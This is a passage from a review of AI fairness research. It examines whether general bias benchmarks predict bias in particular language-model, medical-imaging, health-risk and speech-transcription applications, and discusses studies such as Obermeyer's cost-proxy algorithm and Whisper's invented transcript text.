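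GPT-5.5's negative score partly reflects the wording of the questions. In hiring and housing, the prompt asking for a decision also included an instruction to select one candidate. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.02. In these areas, all six models also tended to favour the candidate listed first. Removing one word, such as "likely", from a simplified prompt could change a model's score by up to 0.46.

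The score also does not measure whether a prediction is right, and it penalises a model that declines to predict, even if declining is reasonable. Equal treatment is a disputed goal, and Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that some theories of justice would favour the marginalised candidate when qualifications are equal.

### The impossibility argument for language models

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2025), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that a general-purpose language model cannot be fair by even one non-trivial measure, in the strict sense that researchers apply to single-purpose systems. Their four reasons concern protected attributes in text, the treatment of content producers, the variety of uses and the combination of models. Despite the title, they acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and they often call a goal "infeasible" rather than impossible.

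Some lenders try to be fair by withholding protected attributes from a model. They can delete the column for sex from a table of borrowers, but a language model learns from ordinary text, which contains such information throughout. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Removing "Portugal" would also remove the hint that she speaks Portuguese and went to Brazil. Subtler clues, such as an author's choice of pronouns, are harder to remove, and language models can guess people's age, location and gender from their Reddit profiles.

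Removing every clue to protected attributes from the training text is nearly impossible, since it would destroy much of what the model is supposed to learn. The model's decisions can still be fair, because a model can detect an applicant's sex and give men and women the same answer. A model can also discriminate without ever receiving a protected attribute, by using a proxy such as a postcode. In a single application, a deployer can remove names and other explicit signs from CVs, although the model may still guess the attribute from what remains.

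The argument about content producers is narrower. Some researchers judge a search engine by whether it gives comparable websites or businesses a fair share of attention. This measure still works when a user asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco. But if the user asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot may draw on several websites and send visitors to none of them. The measure is then satisfied because the websites are treated equally, but it is no longer useful. This is a problem with the measure, which developers could reduce by linking to sources or paying for them. It has little to do with discrimination unless the producers who lose out belong disproportionately to a protected group.

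The argument most relevant to unanticipated uses is that populations, uses and protected attributes combine into too many requirements. Anthis and colleagues cite a theorem by Lechner and colleagues, but it rules out only a guarantee of fairness for every possible population. Much of the remaining difficulty is the amount of work. A developer who wanted to cover 50 uses in 20 populations, for six protected attributes and every pair of them, would need 21,000 tests. That is impractical by hand but not impossible, and Anthis and colleagues suggest using AI to run more evaluations.

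The requirements can also conflict. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, but someone editing an email about a sexist incident needs the model to understand gender, and a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing information about gender from the model would help the lender but hurt the other two. Anthis and colleagues say that developers would have to change the relevant associations for one task at a time, which current methods cannot do reliably.

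This rules out a single rule for using gender, but not a model that adjusts to the task. In the customer service scenarios of Bhargava and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the candidates equally in every scenario when deciding, but predicted unequal outcomes in most of them. It could do this because the prompts made the task clear. If a sociologist and an employer both ask which of two candidates is more likely to get the job, and neither gives a reason, the model can't tell the two uses apart. No model can satisfy both uses if they call for different answers to the same input, but a deployer can often avoid this problem by telling the model what the answer is for.

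### Fair parts and unfair systems

The last part of the argument concerns systems that combine several models, such as a chatbot that passes instructions to an image generator. Anthis and colleagues rely on *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018), which proves that a system built from fair components can still be unfair.

One of Dwork and Ilvento's examples can be read as two colleges with the same admissions rule. Everyone in group B is a middling student with a 75% chance of an offer. Half of group A are strong students, who always get an offer, and half are weaker students, who have a 50% chance. Each college therefore admits 75% of both groups. But if everyone applies to both colleges and the decisions are independent, the share with at least one offer is 93.75% in group B (1 − 0.25²) and 87.5% in group A (the average of 100% and 75%). Demographic parity holds at each college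 but fails for getting at least one offer, which is the result that matters most to students. Dwork and Ilvento see this partly as a weakness of group measures, because the second application brings individual students' chances closer together.

Competition between systems can create larger gaps. Suppose a web page has room for one advertisement, and a seller of household goods always outbids an employer when both want it. Two people are equally qualified for the employer's job, and the employer treats them identically, bidding for each half the time. If the seller bids for the first person 80% of the time and the second 20%, the first sees the job advertisement 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5) and the second 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

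Trying to correct such a gap can hide it. If the seller mainly targets new mothers, the employer may notice that too few women see the job advertisement and start bidding more for all women. Men and women may then see the advertisement at equal rates, while mothers still rarely see it. The employer may not know which women are mothers, since employers often cannot legally collect that information.

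Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two non-trivial tasks there are systems that are each fair alone, in the sense that similarly qualified people have similar chances, but become unfair when they compete. They did not prove that this happens to every pair of systems, and they also found a remedy. A website can choose one advertiser at random for each visitor and apply only that advertiser's fair rule. This keeps the system fair for both tasks, but the website shows fewer advertisements. Testing each system separately is therefore not enough to establish that the combination is fair, although fair combinations are possible.

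Combinations of language models can behave similarly. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025) describes 20 simulated systems in which language models debated predictions about people's income or credit risk. Some systems had larger accuracy gaps between groups than their component models did, and others had smaller ones. The paper concludes that no one can predict a system's behaviour from its components. Twenty systems on two datasets are too few to establish this in general, but they show that a system does not always inherit the fairness of its components.

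Fairness can also depend on how people use a system's output. A risk tool for courts may come with a guarantee that its cutoffs keep racial disparities below some limit. Selbst and colleagues point out that the guarantee can fail if judges follow the tool's advice only some of the time, especially if they depart from it more often for one group.

### A minimum test for every use

Some failures are unacceptable in nearly every use. A model should not insult an ethnic group unprompted, whether it is answering customers, summarising CVs or tutoring children. Raman and colleagues stress context, but they say developers should still fix "clear and egregious" problems, such as training data in which every depiction of a group is offensive. They also want developers to report general links between a model's behaviour and group membership, because deployers can use these to decide where to look for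 problems.

For the property deeds, the county needed a model that could quote a racist clause without adding insults of its own. This suggests that a general test should count the derogatory content a model adds, rather than every appearance of a racist word.

Current models may do well on a test like this. Bhargava and colleagues also ran their six models on BOLD, a benchmark in which a model continues sentences taken from Wikipedia articles about different groups. They used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. For every model, the mean gap between the groups with the highest and lowest average scores across five areas, including race, gender and religion, was at most 0.0006. The test cannot help a deployer choose between these six models, but it could still catch a new model that produced abuse about one group in particular. It would miss a model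 that was equally abusive about every group, because the gap would be zero, so a minimum test should also report how often a model produces derogatory content at all.

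## Whether general bias scores predict bias in particular tasks

A deployer considering a new use will often find no fairness results for it, only a general bias score from a test not tied to any particular application. Developers present these scores as signs of progress. Lum, Anthis and colleagues point out in *Bias in Language Models* (2024) that Google and Anthropic both described a lower score on the BBQ benchmark as an improvement on their earlier models. If models with low scores also discriminated less in hiring, lending and tutoring, one test could cover many uses the developer had not planned for.

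Researchers check this by scoring several models on a general test and in an application, then calculating the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no such relation, and −1 means the models that look best on the general test do worst in the application. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a general test, from least to most biased, and 2, 1, 4, 3 and 5 in a hiring task. The rank correlation is 0.8, and a deployer who picks the model with the best general score gets the second-least biased model in the hiring task.

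Some studies instead calculate the correlation across occupations within a single model. A high correlation means that a model linking nursing with women in the general test also does so in the application. This helps a developer trace the source of a model's problems, but a deployer cannot use it to choose between two models.

### Word associations and errors in applications

Early work on this question dealt with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. The usual general test for them, the Word Embedding Association Test, measures whether career words, for example, are closer to male words than to female ones. For a word w and two word lists A and B, it calculates

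s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B,

where cos is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. If "salary" has an average similarity of 0.4 to the male words and 0.3 to the female words, its value is 0.1. The final score compares the values of the career words with those of the family words, in units of the standard deviation.

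Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, made word embeddings more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by changing the positions of words in the finished embeddings. They trained hundreds of applications on these embeddings and measured how much error rates differed between groups. Some applications identified whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" is the nurse or the farmer, and others detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

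The general bias score had a clear positive correlation with bias only in the pronoun task, and there it was moderate and appeared with only one of two embedding methods. In English hate speech detection, the correlation for the share of hateful tweets found was moderately positive when the team had adjusted the finished embeddings, but moderately negative when it had edited the training text. In Spanish there was mostly no correlation, and some of the exceptions were negative. Lowering the general score could therefore have widened the error gap in an application. The correlation was probably clearest in the pronoun task because that task uses many of the same career words as the general test.

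Language models such as BERT complicate the general test because they represent a word differently in each sentence. Testers have to put the word into a sentence, usually one that seems to have no meaning of its own. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, scored 20 random sets of occupations with several such sentences. The scores from "There is the ..." and "The ... is there" had a slight negative correlation, although the two sentences contain the same words. Scores were more stable when the team used the representation of only the target word instead of the whole sentence. If two versions of a general test disagree this much, they cannot both predict bias in an application.

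Delobelle and colleagues also trained five models to predict people's occupations from short biographies, and compared the gap in true-positive rates between men and women with the models' general bias scores. Most of the correlations were negative. They expected this because a larger gap means more bias, while on some of the general measures a higher score means less bias, so a strong negative correlation could mean the measures agree. Yet they concluded that existing general measures do not correlate with unfair allocation in applications. Five models are too few to settle whether the measures agree.

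Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared more models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, covering 19 in all, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. They used two general bias tests, one based on embeddings and the other on the probability of pleasant and unpleasant words in sentences about a group. They compared the results with bias in detecting toxic comments, detecting hate speech and completing sentences from Wikipedia. For gender, race and religion, they calculated how much each score varied between groups, then correlated these variances across models. The 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73. Of these, 11 were positive and 13 negative, and few were statistically significant. Five more correlations, for stereotypes, ranged from −0.32 to 0.10.

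Some of these correlations were low because the tests measured different things. The embedding test used pleasant and unpleasant words, but most of the applications measured toxicity. When Cao and colleagues switched to toxic and non-toxic words, eight of the nine correlations with toxicity in the applications rose and the ninth stayed the same. The average rose from 0.11 to 0.39, and the correlation for gender in sentence completion from 0.21 to 0.91. But they chose the new words from one of the application datasets, which a developer who does not know the application could not do.

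### Changing a model before fine-tuning

Developers normally fine-tune a model like BERT before using it in an application, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. Fine-tuning may overwrite the model's existing biases or add others. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* by fine-tuning a model called RoBERTa for two tasks, predicting occupations from online biographies and recognising toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

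The biases initially appeared to persist after fine-tuning. Across 28 occupations, the original model's association of an occupation with women had a correlation of 0.43 with the fine-tuned classifier's relative accuracy on women in that occupation. Across 50 terms for groups, such as "gay" and "Muslim", negative sentiment in the original model had a correlation of 0.59 with false alarms in the toxicity classifier. Both correlations were statistically significant.

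But the fine-tuning data contain many of the same patterns as the original training text. If most surgeons in both are men, the model will show similar biases before and after fine-tuning even if none carry over. Steed and colleagues therefore controlled for the share of biographies in each occupation that were about women. A 10% rise in that share was associated with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true-positive rates. A change in the general score as large as debiasing produced for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in that ratio, in the opposite direction from what bias transfer would predict. In the toxicity task, the general score mattered more, but still less than the fine-tuning data.

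Experiments that changed the model directly supported the same conclusion. When fine-tuning started from random weights, which carry no earlier biases, the pattern of gaps across occupations still correlated at 0.93 with that of the normal model. A standard debiasing method also helped little, and the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a man's biography as from a woman's. However, balancing the numbers of men and women in the fine-tuning data had little effect either. Steed and colleagues suggest that the share of women is only a proxy for bias in the data, because rebalancing does not alter the wording of the remaining biographies.

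Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, had somewhat better results. They trained RoBERTa on one dataset with a method for reducing bias, then fine-tuned it on another dataset without the method. For hate speech, they added up how far the false-alarm rate for each of 25 group terms was from the overall rate. A classifier fine-tuned directly on posts from the social network Gab scored 20.0, and one that first had the bias-reduction training scored 12.2. But a classifier given the same extra training without bias reduction scored 14.0, so the extra training accounted for most of the improvement.

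Reducing bias before fine-tuning had its clearest benefit for tweets in African American English. A classifier fine-tuned directly wrongly flagged 21.2% of these tweets, assuming all of them were harmless. Extra training alone lowered this to 21.0%, and extra training with bias reduction lowered it to 18.8%. In a pronoun task, however, the accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 points with direct fine-tuning and 9.3 points when bias reduction came first.

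Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, tried this with newer models and with tasks closer to real decisions. They asked versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Simply training the models away from the stereotyped answer made two of them choose the opposite answer almost every time. The team therefore added a penalty for any difference between the probabilities of the two answers, and another that kept the model close to its original behaviour on neutral text. The average difference fell by 85% to 93%.

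The team then fine-tuned the models to predict employment, credit risk and whether income exceeded $50,000. Fairness improved over the original models in 23 of 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three tasks and three fairness measures. The p-values were 0.019 for demographic parity, 0.019 for equalized odds and 0.089 for equal accuracy, the last of which is not significant at the usual 5% level. The tests were one-sided and treated the nine comparisons for each measure as independent, although they reused the same three datasets.

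The improvements in the tasks were also much smaller than in the general score. In the income task, the difference in selection rates between men and women fell by only 2% to 3% (for Llama 3.1, from 0.308 to 0.303). In the credit task, Llama 3.1's difference more than doubled, from 0.050 to 0.118.

Removing stereotypes may therefore help somewhat, but this does not make the general score a good guide to choosing a model. Of the three original models, Phi-3 had the weakest gender stereotypes on the general test, yet after fine-tuning it had the largest difference in selection rates in all three tasks. Three models are too few to establish a general rule.

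### Models adapted by prompting

Many deployers never fine-tune a model and instead write an instruction, called a prompt, without changing the model's weights. The model's biases might be more likely to persist without new training to overwrite them. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, using two sizes of Llama 3 and one model each from the Falcon and Mistral families.

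They used 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and contain a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose that occupation for male pronouns than for female ones. They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations, then from its answers to multiple-choice questions about the same sentences. The correlation between the two measurements across occupations was at least 0.94 in every model. It stayed at 0.92 or above even when the prompt told the model to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny.

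Largely the same team extended this work a year later in *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025). They found correlations of at least 0.97 when models reasoned step by step, and at least 0.90 for one model when its prompt included 20 to 100 worked examples. For questions about other attributes, the lowest correlation for any model ranged from 0.42 for nationality to 0.99 for socioeconomic status. The main gender results are the same in both papers, so the second does not independently confirm them.

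The amount of bias can change even when the correlation is high. If prompting halved the gap for every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. Similarly, the larger Llama 3 model's average gap fell from 22.0% to 9.9%, although the correlation was 0.94. The correlation was not high for every prompt. When the researchers told the smaller Llama 3 model that everyone in a mostly female occupation was a man, and the reverse for a mostly male one, the correlation was −0.62 and the average gap fell from 27.8% to 18.1%. With the same prompt, the correlation for the Falcon model was still 0.87.

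These correlations also leave open which model a deployer should choose. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the larger Llama 3 model had the smallest average gap of the four, just as it had before prompting. The smaller one, however, went from the largest gap to the second smallest. The rank correlation across the four models is 0.4, which means little with so few. (The published results for prompts without examples are no use for this comparison, because they are identical to two decimal places for Mistral and the smaller Llama 3, probably through a copying error.)

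The multiple-choice question is hardly a new application either, since it uses the same sentences as the general test. The results are good evidence that a model's gender associations persist when the question format changes, but much weaker evidence that a pronoun test can predict how the model will assess CVs for an employer.

### Bedtime stories, personas and language exercises

Lum and colleagues compared a general bias test with uses that looked quite different from it. They call standard benchmarks "trick tests" because the tester sets up an artificial situation to bring out a simple association between a group and an answer. They argue that tests should instead reflect realistic use and tangible effects, and call such tests RUTEd evaluations.

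For the general test, they gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities that the next word would be male ("he", "boy") or female ("her", "girl"). They did this for 40 occupations, half of them mostly male and half mostly female. They then asked for three kinds of text about the same occupations:

- a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the job;
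- a persona, which is a short sketch of an imaginary user that product designers work with, in this case someone with that job;
- a very short paragraph about someone with the job, for a person learning English.

Each model wrote at least 30 texts of each kind for each occupation. The researchers counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns referred to males, and as female otherwise. They left out texts with no gendered pronouns.

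The study used three measures, each based on p_m, the probability of a male result for an occupation, and p_f, the probability of a female one. *Neutrality* is the average size of the difference, |p_m − p_f|, so zero is best. *Skew* is the average of p_m − p_f, which shows whether the model favours men overall. *Stereotype* is the average probability of a result that fits the stereotype minus the average probability of one that goes against it.

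These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose one model makes 90% of plumbers and 10% of nurses male. Its neutrality score is 0.8, its skew is 0 and its stereotype score is 0.8. A second model makes everyone male, so its neutrality score is 1, its skew is 1 and its stereotype score is 0. The first model is better on skew but worse on stereotype.

Lum and colleagues tested nine models but could not get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral. That left seven for the comparison with the general test, three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Google's Flan-PaLM. The rank correlations were:

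| Use | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The nine correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. Each of the three measures and each of the three uses had at least one correlation that was not positive.

The general test was also no help in choosing a model. For each measure, Lum and colleagues took the model that looked least biased on the general test and checked whether it was also the least biased in each use. It was not in any of the nine attempts. Picking at random among the seven models would succeed about 1.3 times in nine on average, and would fail every time about a quarter of the time if the attempts were independent, so the general test did no better than chance but not clearly worse. Among the three Llama 2 models alone,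 the model picked using the general test was the least biased in three of nine attempts, which is the average for random picks.

In this comparison, however, Lum and colleagues treat the lowest score as the least biased even when it is negative, so a model that wrote only about women would rank as least biased on skew. This flaw affects which model is chosen as "least biased" but not the rank correlations.

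Bias in one use did not predict bias in another well either. Averaged over the three measures, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. This may be the more troubling result for unanticipated uses, because it suggests that a developer could replace the general test with a realistic test of one use and still learn little about bias in another.

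Lum and colleagues also checked whether the wording of their prompts explained the low correlations between the general test and the particular uses. They gave the Llama 2 models ten versions of the general prompt and ten versions of the prompt for each use. The results varied more between versions of the general prompt than between versions of the prompt for the same use, and the correlations remained low.

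None of these tests measured effects on people. They can show that a general bias score does not match the bias in bedtime stories, but not how much those stories harm the children who hear them. The three uses are also simpler than real ones because the prompts are fixed and no conversation follows. In the version published in 2025, Lum and colleagues conclude that there "may not yet be evidence" to justify using standard benchmarks as reliable proxies for real-world bias.

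### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they adapt models in different ways. Fine-tuning changes the model and adds the biases of a new dataset, while prompting does neither. Steed and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data accounted for most of the link between general scores and later bias. The strongest correlations come from studies of prompting, but Lum and colleagues also used only prompting and found hardly any correlation.

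Matching the measures also matters, as Cao and colleagues' experiment with toxic words showed. But mismatched measures cannot be the whole explanation, because Lum and colleagues used the same three formulas for the general test and for each use. They compared different tasks, one measuring the next word after "accountant is" and the other the pronouns in a whole story, whereas Mackraz and colleagues asked about the same sentences twice. Few English sentences continue "accountant is" with "he", so Lum and colleagues' general test may have relied on words that the model would almost never choose.

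Sample size is a further difference. A correlation from a small sample has to be large before it can be distinguished from chance. With n models, the smallest correlation that is significant at the 5% level is

r = t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on n. For seven models t is 2.571, so r is about 0.75. (This is the formula for ordinary correlations. For rank correlations, such as those of Lum and colleagues, the exact cutoff is about 0.79.) The table applies the formula to the studies above.

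| Study | Correlation across | Number | Smallest significant correlation | Correlations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delobelle and colleagues | models | 5 | 0.88 | mostly negative |
| Lum and colleagues | models | 7 | 0.75 | −0.39 to 0.57 |
| Cao and colleagues, sentence completion | models | 12 | 0.58 | −0.58 to 0.67 |
| Cao and colleagues, toxicity and hate speech detection | models | 19 | 0.46 | −0.38 to 0.73 |
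| Steed and colleagues, biographies | occupations | 28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Mackraz and colleagues | occupations | 40 | 0.31 | 0.94 or more |

If the true correlation between scores on a general test and bias in a particular use were 0.5, the test would be moderately useful, but a study of seven models would find a significant correlation only about one time in five. Researchers would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of finding one. Even the highest correlation that Lum and colleagues found, 0.57, is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9. Their seven models also come from only two families, so they may amount to fewer than seven independent cases.

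The lack of a significant correlation is therefore only weak evidence that there is no relation. But sample size cannot fully explain the result, because Lum and colleagues also found no correlation across the 40 occupations within the Llama 2 models, where a moderate one would have been easy to detect. That analysis is the closest comparison with the results of Mackraz and colleagues, and it suggests that how much the tasks differ matters a good deal. The models and the general tests also differed, so nobody can yet say how much of the disagreement is due to the tasks.

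For now, a deployer has more reason to trust a general score when the test uses nearly the same task as the intended use and measures bias in the same way. Otherwise, testing the intended use directly is often practical. The bedtime story test required 1,200 stories from most of the models, and a deployer can generate these automatically and count the pronouns with a short program.

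## Evidence from medical data and speech transcription

Medical records can show whether an AI system leaves anyone worse off, because they link its output to what later happened to the patient. A count of pronouns in bedtime stories shows only how a model writes. Using medical records and recordings of real speech, researchers have found unequal treatment in systems that looked fair or accurate by ordinary measures.

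### Fair on cost, unfair on illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who needs one. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

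The score predicted each patient's medical costs, and Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have nearly the same costs. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

Both comparisons are tests of calibration. If R is the score and Y is an outcome, the score is unbiased when

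E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white].

This was roughly true when Y was cost but false when Y was the number of chronic conditions, because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the likely reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by doctors. Because of this gap, even a multicalibrated forecast of cost would understate how ill Black patients were.

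Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically for the programme. In a simulation, the researchers replaced white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill, which raised the Black share to 46.5%.

No real algorithm would achieve that, because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have. The researchers also trained three algorithms in the same way, each to predict a different outcome, which gives a better idea of what a developer could do. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each algorithm.

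| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each algorithm was reasonably good at finding both expensive and ill patients, so a developer could have defended any of them. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first algorithm and the last.

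A name-swap audit gives a system cases that differ only in a sign of group membership. It would have missed this problem because the algorithm did not use race, so changing a patient's race would not have changed the score. The researchers found it only because they had records of how ill the patients were.

The algorithm was designed to choose patients for extra care, so the developer had anticipated this use. But the same score might have been fair for an insurer estimating next year's bills. A developer who had tested it for that purpose could have reported good calibration for both groups, and a hospital that relied on that report to choose patients would have made the same mistake.

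Doctors did little to correct the algorithm. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%. The reported p-value for the difference is 0.83, so it may be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then had the algorithm predict a mixture of health and cost instead, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

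### Fair in one hospital, unfair in another

A model can predict the right outcome and still become unfair when it is used on different patients. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, or to classify whether the X-ray was normal. They measured how often each model missed illness in groups defined by age, race, sex, or sex and race together. They then tested the models on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

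On the Boston data, ordinary models missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the methods for reducing unfairness closed this gap with little loss of overall accuracy.

Yang and colleagues tested whether such improvements carried over by calculating the correlation across models between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, for 16 combinations of task and attribute. For fluid around the lungs and age, the correlation was 0.98, so the fairest models in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three were positive but below 0.5.

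The Boston test was therefore a reasonable guide in the other eight combinations, but a hospital with only the Boston results would not know which eight. Accuracy carried over more reliably, since models that did better in Boston also did better elsewhere in every combination. Even when that ranking holds, accuracy can fall on outside data. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found models that lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy people they correctly clear) on such data.

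In a preprint of the same study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang and colleagues trained a model on X-rays from Stanford to recognise normal images. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly cleared ill men and ill women differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston X-rays, the rate rose by 0.8 points for men and 3.9 for women, leaving a gap of 3.2 points that nothing in the Stanford results had indicated.

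The researchers also looked for a better way to choose a model when the new hospital's data are not available. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute, choosing a model whose internal representations contained little information about the patient's group worked better on average than choosing the one with the smallest fairness gap at the original hospital. This supports the idea behind fair representations, but doesn't guarantee fairness at a particular hospital. The evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ suggests. A rank test comparing two sets of 42 results cannot produce a value that small, so the researchers probably counted repeated resamples of the same results as separate observations.

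Even on data from the same source as their training data, models with smaller error-rate gaps between age groups had larger calibration gaps when judging whether an X-ray was normal (a correlation of −0.85). A hospital that wanted a yes-or-no answer could therefore need a different model from one that wanted a probability.

### Working out what changed

A hospital that finds a new fairness gap also needs to know what caused it. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed a method that compares the original data with a small sample from the new setting:

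1. Draw a graph of what causes what. For skin disease, age and sex affect which conditions people get, and all of these affect the photograph.
2. Add a variable S for the setting, with S = 0 for the original data and S = 1 for the new data.
3. For each variable in the graph, reweight the records so that its causes have the same distribution in both settings. Then test whether the variable itself still differs. If it does, draw an arrow to it from S.
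4. Use the arrows to work out which fairness measures should carry over.

The reweighting separates real changes from side effects of other changes. Suppose a skin condition affects 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones in both hospitals, but older patients make up 20% of the first hospital's patients and 40% of the second's. The condition is then more common in the second hospital (9% against 7%). Reweighting by age removes this difference because the hospitals differ only in their age distribution.

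In that case, fairness may carry over to the new setting. The gap in equalized odds stays the same if people with the same outcome and the same protected attribute have the same distribution of model inputs in both settings. For demographic parity, the inputs need to have the same distribution in both settings among people with the same protected attribute, whatever their outcome. Both conditions still hold if only the mix of ages changes.

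Real changes involved several differences at once. Schrouff and colleagues trained a model on 12,024 US skin cases and tested it on 1,843 from Colombia. The model listed three possible conditions for each patient, and they counted it as correct if the right one was among them. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05 percentage points in the US data to 12.86 in the Colombian data. The Colombian patients were older, some skin conditions were more or less common even among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed, so none of the requirements for fairness to carry over were met.

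The team used the same method to explain why a fairness adjustment could fail in a new setting. They trained a model on general intensive care patients at a Boston hospital to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it in the hospital's heart units. They adjusted it to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. In general intensive care, the accuracy gap between age groups fell from 7 percentage points to 0.8. In the heart units, the gap in equalized odds rose from 0.05 to 0.16, and the accuracy gap reached 11.4 points. The heart units treated different illnesses, and the model was not given patients' reasons for admission.

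A hospital can use this method to learn whether to worry about its patients' ages, its cameras or its mix of diseases. The method cannot prove that nothing else has changed, because a real difference may not show up in a small sample and the graph is an assumption. It also needs data from the new setting, so developers can use it in advance only for settings they already have in mind.

Medical foundation models, which developers train on large image collections for others to adapt to many tasks, could make such changes less harmful if their training data came from many hospitals. Baxter and Germani (2026) consider this argument in *Foundational values for foundation models*, but report, from experience rather than a count, that most such models come from a single centre and a single dataset. They also note that researchers choose these models mainly because their own data is scarce. A hospital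 in that position may have too few patients in each group to check whether the adapted model is fair.

### Invented text in transcripts

OpenAI released Whisper, a model that turns speech into text, in 2022. The copy of its *Model Card* on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, warns that accuracy varies by accent and dialect, and that error rates may be higher for some races, genders and ages. The copy published by DeepInfra, a company that hosts models, recommends against using Whisper in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts" and urges users to test it in their own setting first.

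In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on speech from people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In spring 2023, they ran 13,140 audio segments, each about a sentence long, through Whisper twice. The segments came from recorded interviews with 437 people. Because invented text tends to change between runs, they looked for transcripts that contained extra words and differed from one run to the next. After checking these by hand, they found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, since the method misses any invented text that is identical in both runs.

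Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of segments from people without it (p = 0.019). The gap was similar when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, sex, race and education. Of the affected transcripts, 38% contained violence, false associations or false authority, such as an invented link to a website. After one speaker described his wife's call to the doctor, Whisper added a question about what kind of handicap she had.

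The size of the gap depends on the unit of comparison. Per segment, the rate of invented text was about 1.4 times as high for people with aphasia as for the others. They said fewer words per segment, so their rate per word was about 1.9 times as high. But their segments were also twice as long, so their rate per hour of audio was about 30% lower. A hospital that compared appointments of equal length might therefore find no disadvantage for patients with aphasia, even though their transcripts would contain more invented text per word spoken.

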